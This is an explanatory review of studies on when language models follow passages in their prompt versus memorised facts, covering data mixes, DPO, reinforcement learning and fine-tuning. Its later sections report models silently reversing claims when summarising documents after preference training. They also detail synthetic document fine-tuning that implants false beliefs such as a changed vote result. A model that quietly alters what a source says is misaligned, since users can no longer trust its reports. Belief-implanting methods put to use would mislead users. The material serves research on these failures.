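Kim's team trained an eight-layer transformer on short biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. In one version, each document contained a single paragraph about one person, so no fact appeared twice. A model trained on these documents could recall the facts but never learned to take an answer from a passage. In the other version, each document covered three people and gave two differently worded paragraphs about each, in shuffled order. A model trained on this version learned both skills.

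Documents that repeat a fact push a model towards its prompt. When a person's birth city first appears in a document, the model can predict it only from its weights. When the city appears again, the model can also copy it from the earlier paragraph, which reduces its training error. Developers often remove repeated text from their data, and Kim and colleagues warn that removing too much could weaken the model's ability to use earlier text.

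As described earlier, errors in 1% of the details in the opening paragraphs were enough to make the model follow its memory instead of its prompt. Such a small error rate can matter because the model's memory is also very accurate. Copying from an earlier paragraph is always right in clean documents, but only 99% of the time in documents with these errors. By the end of training, the model gave correct details an average probability of 99.7% from memory alone, so memory was slightly more reliable than copying.

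The model's attention helps explain why the errors also made it worse at answering from a passage. When the passage was about a person absent from its training data, the model gradually attended less to the answer in the passage and more to the person's name. It had learned to rely on memory in general, even when it had no stored facts about the person.

Making some people much more common than others prevented most of this damage. In the skewed version, a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank, so the tenth most common person appeared a tenth as often as the most common. The top 5% of people account for roughly three-quarters of all appearances, and the bottom 5% for less than 0.5%. The model can't memorise the rarest people well, so it still benefits from reading about them.

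| Details with errors | Right answers about new people, all equally common in training | Right answers about new people, skewed frequencies in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Only training data with both skewed frequencies and errors produced a model that relied on its memory more when it was more confident. With 1% errors, the model gave the memory answer in 97% of conflicts about the most common people, while still following the passage for the rarest people. Without errors, the figure for the most common people was only 19.5%, even with skewed frequencies.

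The right mix probably depends on how much a model can store. When trained on 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000, the small transformer never learned to recall them reliably and kept using the context. A steeper skew also prevented recall, because most people appeared too rarely, while a milder one let the reading skill decline. A larger model could memorise more of the rare facts, so it might need a different mix.

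### Changing only the error rate

To test whether fine-tuning could have the same effect as pretraining, Kim and colleagues took models already pretrained on the skewed data for up to 16,000 steps and trained them for 500 more on documents about 1,000 people. A model pretrained with 1% errors became less likely to answer from memory rather than the prompt after fine-tuning on clean documents. A model pretrained on clean documents had almost never answered from memory, but began to do so after fine-tuning on documents with errors. This second effect was strongest for the facts the model was most confident about, and it grew as the error rate rose from 1% to 10%.

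This is strong evidence that the direction of the change depends on the data. The runs with different error rates had the same number of steps and the same format, so neither can explain the different results. The experiment can't show how many such examples a full-sized chat model would need, or whether the change would extend beyond biographies.

The researchers suggest adjusting the error rate in the fine-tuning passages to control how much a model relies on its prompt. A developer whose model reads unreliable web pages could add errors, and one whose model reads a checked legal database could remove them. This method would be crude for the coffee-machine company. Training with random errors might help the model resist a draft that says "140 days", but it would also make the model resist the real change to "14 days", because both contradict a firmly stored answer.

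Kim and colleagues found a similar shift from context to memory during real pretraining, in saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When a passage gave a false capital, early checkpoints tended to repeat it, and later ones tended to give the real capital. By the end of pretraining, the larger models relied on memory more strongly than the smaller ones did. Olmo-7B showed the same pattern.

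The checkpoints are weaker evidence about the cause, since nobody varied Pythia's training text. A model also can't answer from memory until it has learned the capital, so part of the shift comes from the model learning more facts. But Pythia-6.9B remained good at reading the capitals of invented countries from the prompt throughout training, as did the small transformer trained on skewed data. Web text has a similar skew, with a few very common facts and many rare ones.

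### The same instructions with and without passages

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, ran a comparable test on full-sized models. They made two versions of a dataset of 29,000 instructions with responses. One version included supporting passages, each placed just before the part of the response it supported, and the other left them out. They fine-tuned each base model separately on both versions for three epochs.

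Training with passages raised accuracy on test questions that also came with passages by an average of 5.5 percentage points across 11 question sets and three base models. The gains were larger on NQ-Conflict, a set of questions whose passages contradict what models have usually learned. The two largest models in the table were trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

| Accuracy on NQ-Conflict | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
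|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (LoRA) | 60.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (LoRA) | 65.2% | 83.1% |

Some scores fell; for example, Llama 2 lost almost 10 points on one set of factual questions. The models trained with passages also did worse than the others when the test questions came without passages.

Training with passages also affected which facts the models stored. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write a false answer for each training example and a passage to support it. Models trained on the false answers alone forgot more of the true answers and memorised more of the false ones than models that also saw the passages. A model is therefore less likely to store a claim in its weights if it can read the claim in a passage while learning to produce it.

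This depends on which words count towards the training error. In the comparison above, only the words of the response counted, so the model never had to predict the passage. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also tried counting the words of the passage, and Llama 2's accuracy on NQ-Conflict was then 55.8%, hardly better than with no passages. If a model must predict the passage, storing its contents reduces the training error. The coffee-machine company's handbook training was entirely of this kind, because the model had to predict every word, including "30 days".

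These gains, like the earlier Qwen3 results, come from comparing finished models, so they don't contradict the fall that Goyal and colleagues found within a single run. Another result is harder to reconcile with their account. In the earlier version of the study, Llama 2 scored 75.1% on NQ-Conflict after training with true passages, 62.6% with false ones, and 47.0% with passages about invented things. True passages should be the least useful if the model already knows what they contain. But a model may know the subject and still be unable to predict the response. One training example asks for a fact about recycling, and the response is that Europe recycled 3.67 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2018. Few models could produce that figure without the passage, so the example would count as context-critical even though it contradicts nothing the model knows. Measuring the perplexity of each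 response without its passage would show how common such examples are.

Lee and colleagues found that a half-and-half mixture gave the best balance for a model that must answer both with and without passages. Training two separate models and choosing between them based on whether the prompt contained a passage did slightly better, averaging 56.7% against 55.6%.

Training with passages didn't reduce general ability in this study. Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4% on seven standard benchmarks when trained with passages and 68.2% when trained without them. By contrast, *Dancing in Chains* (2024) found that fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to that text but lowered its scores for following instructions by 37.9%. The scores still fell when the researchers compared only replies of similar length. The results may differ because Lee's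 team added passages to a broad set of instructions, while Vicuna was fine-tuned only on context-dependent tasks.

### Training on false passages

A more direct approach is to train a model on passages that contradict its memory and reward it for giving the answer in the passage. Longpre and colleagues did this in 2021 by swapping names in the passages. The risk is that the model will then take an answer from any passage, even one unrelated to the question.

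In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this with knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). They wanted models to answer from a passage if it was relevant, and otherwise to ignore it and answer from memory. The table illustrates their four kinds of training example using a hypothetical coffee-machine model that had learned the 30-day rule.

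| Passage in the example | Answer that training rewards | Coffee-machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the true answer | The answer in the passage | A notice of the 30-day rule: "30 days" |
| Supports a false answer | The answer in the passage | A notice giving 14 days: "14 days" |
| Doesn't answer the question | The answer the model gave before fine-tuning | A guide to descaling: "30 days" |
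| None | The answer the model gave before fine-tuning | "30 days" |

When a passage is irrelevant, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) trains the model to give the answer it gave before fine-tuning, even if that answer was wrong. Training it on the correct answer would teach it to give answers that its passage doesn't support, which could make it more likely to ignore passages in general. KAFT also trains the model to state whether its answer came from the passage.

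The models are now very old, but the effects of KAFT were large. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, followed false passages 24 times as often after KAFT as after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and passages. It also avoided taking answers from irrelevant passages six times as often. Few of the false answers ended up in its weights. When asked the training questions with no passage, it gave the false answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before fine-tuning.

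Li and colleagues also found that cleaner training data could make a model rely more on context, even without false passages in training. They estimated that in ordinary fine-tuning data, 63% of the passages from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, did not support the answer given. After training on this data, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters followed false passages 15% of the time. Filtering out most of the unsupportive passages raised this to 33%, and removing TriviaQA altogether raised it to 52%. Removing TriviaQA took out a whole question set as well as the bad passages, so it is less clear evidence for the effect of cleaner data than the filtering is. These results agree with the experiments on invented people, in which models also relied less on context after learning from unreliable text.

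Goyal and colleagues found limits to this kind of training. They enlarged Alpaca by 10% with passages containing swapped names, then fine-tuned Llama2-7B on it. The model followed the altered biographies much more often, but its results on the changed quotations did not improve, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. When they enlarged TULU by only 1% with the same kind of data, SQuAD accuracy barely changed. However, reliance on context for the biographies improved very little and continued to fall during training.

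The biographies also use swapped names, so the model improved on the test that most resembled the new data. The other remedy, training only the query and key matrices, did not help with the quotations either.

The fall on SQuAD is surprising because a model that had only learned to follow passages should have kept its score. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the false passages discouraged answers that agree with the facts. If so, the model had partly learned to avoid the answer it remembered, not just to follow the passage. KAFT included many true passages, which may be why it barely changed performance on ordinary questions.

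*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on false passages and avoided the loss on SQuAD. The model's score on questions with several false statements rose from 22.5% to 87.7%, and its SQuAD score rose from 46.0% to 53.3%. But the method also removed irrelevant statements from each passage, used a small classifier to detect conflicts inside the model, and trained the model to attend to the conflicting statements. Any of these could have protected the SQuAD score. The gain was smaller, from 53.1% to 64.4%, on a test where the conflict depended on reasoning rather than a changed fact.

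Training a model to follow false passages also doesn't teach it to answer from memory. *Understanding QA generation* (2026) fine-tuned a Bangla model on true and false passages and scored its answers by their similarity to the expected ones. Given false passages, the model scored 0.87 when the expected answer was in the passage, but only 0.23 when it had to come from memory.

### Learning when a passage matters

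Some questions require a model to accept a statement in the prompt and combine it with a fact from memory. For example, if the prompt says to suppose that Paris is in Italy, the model must remember that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to conclude that the tower would be in Italy too. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning could teach this skill.

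They trained small transformers on a network of artificial facts until the models could combine facts in ways they had not seen. Then they fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of three kinds of question. In the first kind, such as the Eiffel Tower question, the answer is the place named in the premise. In the second, the premise matters but isn't the answer. For example, if Paris were in Spain, people there would speak Spanish. In the third, the premise is irrelevant. For example, if New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France.

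The models quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise named. This works for every question like the Eiffel Tower one, which made up a third of the training data, and fails on the rest. Another third of the questions had irrelevant premises, but the models did not learn when to ignore them, and accuracy on these questions never became high.

The same models reached 100% accuracy when fine-tuning only required them to write out the steps between stored facts, so general forgetting doesn't explain the failure. The networks were also capable of learning the task. When the researchers mixed the same counterfactual questions into pretraining, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three kinds. The networks learned faster when a special token marked the counterfactual questions.

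Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples that asked whether one event causes another. Its accuracy rose from 60–75% to about 90% when the prompt supplied a new causal link, but stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. GPT-4o still relied too much on its memory, unlike the small transformers, which relied too much on the premise. The researchers attribute this to the training that commercial models receive to keep them factual.

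The GPT-4o result is less convincing than the one from the small transformers, because the training set was tiny and some of the contradictory questions have no obvious answer. In one prompt, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. Either answer would be reasonable. The open model Llama 3.1 8B was more like the small transformers in that fine-tuning made it worse at ignoring irrelevant premises.

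A marker can also help in ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues added a special token to training requests whose responses depended on the user's text. The tuned models relied more on the user's text when the token was present. Whoever writes the prompt can then decide when the context matters, rather than leaving that to the model. The coffee-machine company could mark its new return rule, which it knows to be correct. But software that marked every search result would also mark the draft containing "140 days".

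### Does the training carry over to other formats?

Training on passages could teach a model a general rule, such as using a passage whenever it contains the answer, or a habit that works only for prompts like those in the training data. Tests in an unfamiliar format can help to distinguish the two. By that standard, Llama2-7B learned a narrow habit from the swapped names, which improved its answers about altered biographies but not its quotations. The small transformers that balanced memory and context according to their confidence behaved as if they had learned a rule, but Kim and colleagues tested them only on biographies.

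The best evidence for a broader effect is that some of it persisted after a change from text to images and another round of fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues gave the same further training on images to models they had trained with and without text passages. The models trained with passages described images more accurately. On a test that penalised invented details, the Llama 3.1 version trained with passages scored 74.2, compared with 55.7 for the version trained without them. On another test of invented objects, the difference was only 0.4 points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task.

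Variety may explain why this training carried over and the swapped names did not. The 29,000 examples included many kinds of instruction, while the passages added to Alpaca all followed one pattern. Similarly, when O'Neill and colleagues taught models invented facts, the models could use those facts more reliably after training on varied examples. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the number of examples fixed and varying only the number of formats.

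The coffee-machine company could run a small version of that test. Its training examples could state different return periods in policy notices, tables and chat messages, alongside passages that don't answer the question. It could use emails only for testing. If the tuned model answers "14 days" when the new rule is in a notice but "30 days" when it is in an email, the company should add formats to the training data before adding epochs.

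## What does preference training add?

The training data described so far mostly gave the model a response to imitate. Preference training also gives it a response to avoid. Each DPO example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and the loss set out in *Breaking the Chain* (2026) amounts to

loss = −log sigmoid( β × (Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected) ),

where Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since DPO began, and β is a constant (0.1 in that paper). Making the rejected response less likely lowers the loss exactly as much as making the preferred one more likely by the same factor. Suppose a document claims that a vaccine alters human DNA. One summary reports the claim, and another says the study found no such effect. If a rater prefers the second because it seems safer, DPO directly lowers the probability of the accurate summary. The two summaries may be alike in length and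 tone, so the main thing the model can learn from the pair is to change the claim.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no example responses. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks only the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A correct answer therefore gets the same reward whether the model recalled it from memory or read it in a document.

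### Summaries of claims the model disagrees with

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models alter claims in this way, using 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim. In one pair, the first document claims that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA, which models treat as true, and the second claims that COVID-19 vaccines alter it permanently. Each document presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions, so that nothing else in the text makes the claim less credible.

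The researchers asked each model for a one-sentence summary. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if a separate note said that the claim was wrong. The main measure is the gap between two rates:

gap = faithful summaries of claims the model agrees with − faithful summaries of claims it disagrees with.

All 22 checkpoints tested had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. But on contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis, every model's gap was within 5 points of zero. The effect therefore seems to occur only when the document contradicts a firm belief.

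The measure counts all unfaithful summaries equally, although some are much easier to notice than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety topics (health and science misinformation, and stereotypes about social groups) its most common failure was openly refusing to summarise the document, in 46.6% of cases. It reversed the document's claim without saying so in only 1.3%.

### What changed at each stage

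For four models, the developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training. The final stage was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

| Gap in faithful summaries (points) | After supervised tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

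The gap grew almost entirely because the model became less faithful to documents it disagreed with. Tulu-3 70B summarised 92.9% of these faithfully before DPO and 65.5% afterwards, while its rate on the other documents stayed at about 97%. The gap also grew outside safety topics, rising from 5.7 to 21.0 points on factual and mathematical claims.

On safety topics, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% afterwards. Visible alterations of all kinds also rose, but by much less, from about 3% to 17%. Among these, hedging rose from 2.3% to 4.9%, and the model had used almost no disclaimers even before DPO. These figures, from Zahraei and colleagues, don't support their conclusion that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the changes visible.

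The jump also depends on the prompt. The figures above come from tests with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Without that sentence, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 27.2% of the claims on safety topics after DPO, and it more often labelled claims as false in the summary itself. When the researchers also asked it to reason before summarising, its overall gap was 17.6 points before DPO and 17.4 after. The change in the weights was the same in all these tests, so DPO seems to have taught this model a response that some prompts trigger much more than others.

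### Training with and without safety data

To find out whether safety data caused the gap, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from the base Llama-3.1-8B with the Tulu-3 recipe, once on the full data and once without the examples in which the assistant refused, warned or moralised. They used a language model to identify these examples, and repeated some of the remaining ones to keep the number of training steps the same.

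| Gap (points) | Safety topics | Factual and mathematical claims | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning, full data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Supervised tuning, safety data removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| DPO, full data | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data narrowed the post-DPO gap on safety topics by 7.5 points and widened it on factual and mathematical claims by 4.2 points. The researchers suggest that models with less safety training rely more on what they know. The widening is small, about ten of the 248 document pairs in that group, so it may not appear in another run.

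After Zahraei and colleagues filtered out the safety data, about four-fifths of the faithfulness gap on safety topics remained, although they call safety training a primary cause of it. DPO on the filtered data still more than doubled the gap on factual claims, from 10.3 to 25.0 points. The filter may have missed some safety examples, or raters may prefer true statements in general, which would teach a model to correct errors in documents on any subject.

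The released Tulu-3 reward model, which scores responses according to learned preferences, favors faithful responses on some topics but not others. In matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses, it scored the faithful one higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and in most pairs about mathematics, but in only 23.1% of pairs about plain factual falsehoods, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. DPO does not use a reward model, so these results are indirect evidence about the comparisons that the Tulu models learned from. Counting how many of those comparisons reward a changed claim would be more direct.

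### Rebuilding the comparisons

Zahraei and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by rerunning DPO on the pre-DPO version of Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 new pairs. The preferred response in each pair was a faithful summary of a document the model disagreed with. Without a system prompt, the gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model. On safety topics, the share of documents the model disagreed with but still summarized faithfully rose from 55% to 85%.

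This is good evidence that DPO need not produce a gap as large as the original, but it doesn't show that the new pairs taught the model to be faithful. Before DPO, the model's gap was only 6.3 points, and it faithfully summarised 88.4% of the documents it disagreed with, slightly more than the 86.7% after the repair. The original DPO stage also ran for at least 1,000 steps and probably used far more than 1,119 pairs. The repaired model may be more faithful than the original DPO model mainly because it had less preference training. Running DPO on 1,119 ordinary pairs would distinguish between the two explanations.

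The researchers did not test the repaired model's safety or general ability either. It might have lost some of the behaviour that developers use DPO to produce.

### Does this apply to answering questions?

A summary only has to report what the document says, but a user who asks a question may want the truth. The choice of task also mattered in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Zahraei and colleagues therefore repeated their test with three other tasks: answering a question about the study's conclusion, judging whether the document supports its claim, and copying out the conclusion.

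| Gap before and after DPO (points) | Answering | Judging support | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 26.3 → 23.2 | 28.2 → 31.4 | 1.2 → 12.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 13.0 → 35.1 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.0 → 2.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 3.6 → 6.9 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 6.7 → 3.8 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 3.8 → 14.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

When models answered questions, the gap rose after DPO in three of the four models and fell slightly in Tulu-3 8B, which had shown one of the largest increases for summaries. The size of DPO's effect on one task therefore does not reliably predict its size on another. The question prompts also included an instruction to report only information from the document, so the instructions changed along with the task.

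The type of document also affects how often models silently reverse a claim. When seven models summarised 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. The models mostly hedged instead, perhaps because the posts state their claims less forcefully than the invented studies do.

The language model Qwen-2.5 32B did the scoring, so what it learned in training could have affected the results. But five human annotators checked 100 summaries, and their majority vote agreed with Qwen's classification of every one as faithful or unfaithful. This is reassuring, although the sample was small and the summaries all came from one model.

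Zahraei and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the preference data. Another algorithm trained on the same comparisons might produce the same gap. Wangsajaya and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B kept following false passages throughout its preference training. Their model was much smaller and may have learned the relevant facts less firmly, but the result is another reason not to assume that preference training automatically reduces faithfulness.

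The choice of preferred response matters in models that read images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,834 pairs that preferred the factual answer over a false one shown in an image. The trained model followed misleading images less often, but it did not learn to weigh image and text against each other, since it relied more heavily on the accompanying text in some input orders.

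Preference training can also leave a model's use of context almost unchanged. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) measured how much a model's preference for the better response grew when its input became more informative. After DPO and two related methods, the models had learned which response to prefer, but the increase was close to zero for most examples.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

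Models trained to reason at length sometimes fail to follow the prompt. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 164 well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solutions no longer worked. In one puzzle, the task is to work out how a population of rabbits grows if the first pair is permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated "permanently" as "temporarily" and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence.

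The scores count only attempts in which the model had first registered the altered condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B was right 74% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 38% with it on. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 52%, against 66% for the ordinary V3. The drop with reasoning is common, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 70% in both modes.

These results are weak evidence about training. In several comparisons, including the one for Qwen3-32B, the same model ran with its reasoning mode on and off, so the drop came from how the model was used, not from different weights. Jang and colleagues do not identify which part of reinforcement learning might be responsible. The models are also more than a year old.

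*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after on-policy distillation, a related kind of training. The model learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but with token-by-token guidance from a larger model instead of a reward. The researchers asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model questions about scientific papers, then changed the fact in each paper that determined the answer.

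| Qwen3-4B on questions about papers | Before training | After supervised training on reasoning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original paper | 49.0% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| Correct with the altered paper | 44.5% | 42.3% | 39.2% |
| Kept the original answer after the change | 20.1% | 29.6% | 35.8% |

The last row covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original paper. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown that training helped, even though the model had become less responsive to the paper. The model kept its original answer more often after training, by about 5 points where its prior preference for that answer was weakest and 20 points where it was strongest. Supervised training had the same effect to a smaller degree, so the model's learning from its own attempts can't be the whole cause.

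Xu and colleagues point out that when each training question comes with only one document, a model can give the same answer whether it reads the document or relies on memory. They therefore paired each question with two documents that supported different answers, and trained the model to prefer the answer supported by the document it was given. After this training, the model kept the original answer 25.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% after ordinary distillation, and lost only half a point of accuracy on the original papers.

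A reward can also directly target how a model uses evidence. *FaithRL* (2026) rewarded reasoning steps that the supplied evidence supported, and their share rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a reward that trains a model to use good passages but return to its own correct answer when a passage is misleading.

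Even a well-chosen reward has little effect if the model almost never tries the behaviour that earns it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, demonstrated this with small language models trained from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In one type of puzzle, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of chests the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A failed key looks the same either way, so after two failures the probability that the lock has changed is

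0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 57%.

After one failure it is 21%. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer in close to these proportions, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After it, they chose the hammer 10% and 77% of the time. Training had made the models more likely to choose the better option, which was the key after one failure and the hammer after two.

However, none of 90 training runs learned to switch to the hammer when players in the original games rarely did so (in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures). The models became even less likely to try it. The algorithm compares attempts within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. About half of the runs learned to switch when the expected number of groups containing a successful switch was 35. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned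 a switch that none had learned before.

The coffee-machine company could have the same problem if its model, after training on the old handbook, almost never gives the new answer, "14 days". Reinforcement learning would then have few correct answers to reward. Supervised examples that give the new period could make correct answers more common. Without them, the company might need a great deal of reinforcement learning to change the answer.

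## How firmly does a model hold a fact that fine-tuning has put in?

How hard it is to correct the coffee-machine company's model depends on how firmly it holds "30 days". A model that recalls a fact perfectly may still drop it as soon as a user expresses doubt, or it may keep to it through several rounds of argument. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training false facts into models and then trying to argue the models out of them.

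The researchers measured what they call belief depth. A model counts as holding a fact deeply if it uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. "Belief" here refers to a model's behavior and internal activity, and is not a claim about whether the model has experiences.

### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

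The researchers begin with a description, up to several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true. One description states that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. In reality, about 59% of voters rejected the amendment. The description also covers campaign tactics, turnout patterns and legal consequences, which the claim alone would leave open.

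A language model then lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks. It proposes ideas for each type, writes the documents, and revises each one once. The main experiments used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long. Generating them cost roughly $80 per fact.

The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker at the start of every synthetic document. The model is not trained to predict the marker, so it can learn to bring up the subject mainly when the marker is present. Without these precautions, models tended to mention the false fact in answers to loosely related questions.

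Finally, the researchers train a chat model to predict the text of the whole collection, as in pretraining. Most experiments used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with a rank-64 adapter. The researchers trained each model on one of 24 false facts, sorted into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing that contradicts it |
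| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters passed the amendment | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that makes the claim doubtful |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

### Doubt, criticism and debate

Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and model editing, which take less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and used the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights so that a subject leads to a new answer. For example, it could replace 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake.

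In ordinary use, the prompted and fine-tuned models both applied the false facts in tasks that never stated them, such as writing code for a smart oven, although neither did so reliably for the egregiously false ones. The edited models mostly failed to apply the facts. Prompting and fine-tuning differed more when the researchers challenged the models.

In one test, a system prompt told the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the prompted models' belief substantially but the fine-tuned models' belief only slightly. When asked about Kansas, the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that it had failed. The instruction did not identify the false fact, so the test was easier for the prompted model, which had the suspicious claim in its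 prompt, than for the fine-tuned model, which did not.

The researchers also showed models an answer containing the false claim, said it came from another model with false beliefs, and asked them to find the error. Fine-tuned models usually missed it unless the claim was egregious. The Kansas model quibbled about whether a court order still blocked a six-week abortion ban, then repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed.

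In the third challenge, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact for four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly stuck to the false fact and often argued back, citing details from the invented description. Prompted models often backed down. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model finally conceded that its story had serious problems, though it never stated the real result.

Longer reasoning also did little to weaken the model's belief in false facts. The researchers trained six of the false facts into Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. None of the four methods they used to lengthen the reasoning consistently reduced belief, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

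### Evidence works better than argument

The published Kansas debate shows a limit of these tests. Claude attacked the logic of the story, for example by asking how such a narrow vote could have such large effects, but it did not describe the actual vote. When the researchers gave models a full account of the truth, the results were very different.

One test placed the fine-tuned model in a scene where it had just searched the web and found several paragraphs describing what really happened. Its belief in the false fact then fell substantially. Mentioning outside facts that conflicted with the false one had reduced belief much less, because models tended to invent a way for both to be true.

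Slocum and colleagues ran the reverse test by giving the original Llama model, which had never been trained on the false facts, a search result supporting the false account. For most kinds of fact, it adopted the false account about as readily as the fine-tuned models had returned to the true one. A detailed passage therefore seems to override a fact from fine-tuning about as easily as one from pretraining.

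The account had the weakest effect when it was in the system prompt and the strongest when it came from a web search. When it came from a user, the effect fell in between, and was stronger if the user presented it with more authority. Even the weakest version changed the models' answers considerably. All of these tests used a full description, so they don't show what a one-sentence notice would do.

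In another experiment, the prompt repeated a false fact the model had already been trained on. This slightly raised belief in some of the plausible facts and significantly lowered it in the egregious ones. If the prompt and the weights each simply added to an answer's score, repeating a fact could not have lowered belief in it. Stating an absurd claim may lead the model to check it, although the researchers did not test this.

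### Why blatant falsehoods stay fragile

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as wrong. Fine-tuning had evidently added the false law without removing the true one, and the wording of the request determined which one the model used.

The model's earlier knowledge predicts this fragility fairly well. Before training, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each false answer. Across the 24 facts, this probability explained around 60% of the variation in most measures of later belief. In terms of the score gap z_c − z_a, a blatant falsehood starts much further behind the true answer, so the same training leaves it with a smaller lead. A challenge that brings back a little of the earlier knowledge can then put the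 true answer ahead again.

That is probably only part of the explanation. The inverse-square law is connected to much other knowledge, such as the length of a year and the paths of spacecraft, and 40,000 documents can't change all of it. A different result in one Kansas vote contradicts much less. The plausibility grades combine how strongly a single fact is stored with how many other facts support it, so the experiment can't separate the two.

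Warnings in the training data had a similar pattern. The researchers put a notice on every synthetic document saying it was meant to make language models believe something false. Belief in the egregious facts fell, but belief in the others hardly changed. So if a company trains a model on its archive, marking an old policy "superseded" may not stop the model from learning it. Training did not implant the facts when the researchers used chat examples with an explicit instruction to pretend the facts were true, then tested the model without that instruction.

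A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, here to separate true statements from false ones. Except for facts in the egregious grade, ordinary probes mostly classified the false facts as true in both the prompted and the fine-tuned models. The prompted models gave up those facts easily, so this result is poor evidence that a model holds a fact firmly.

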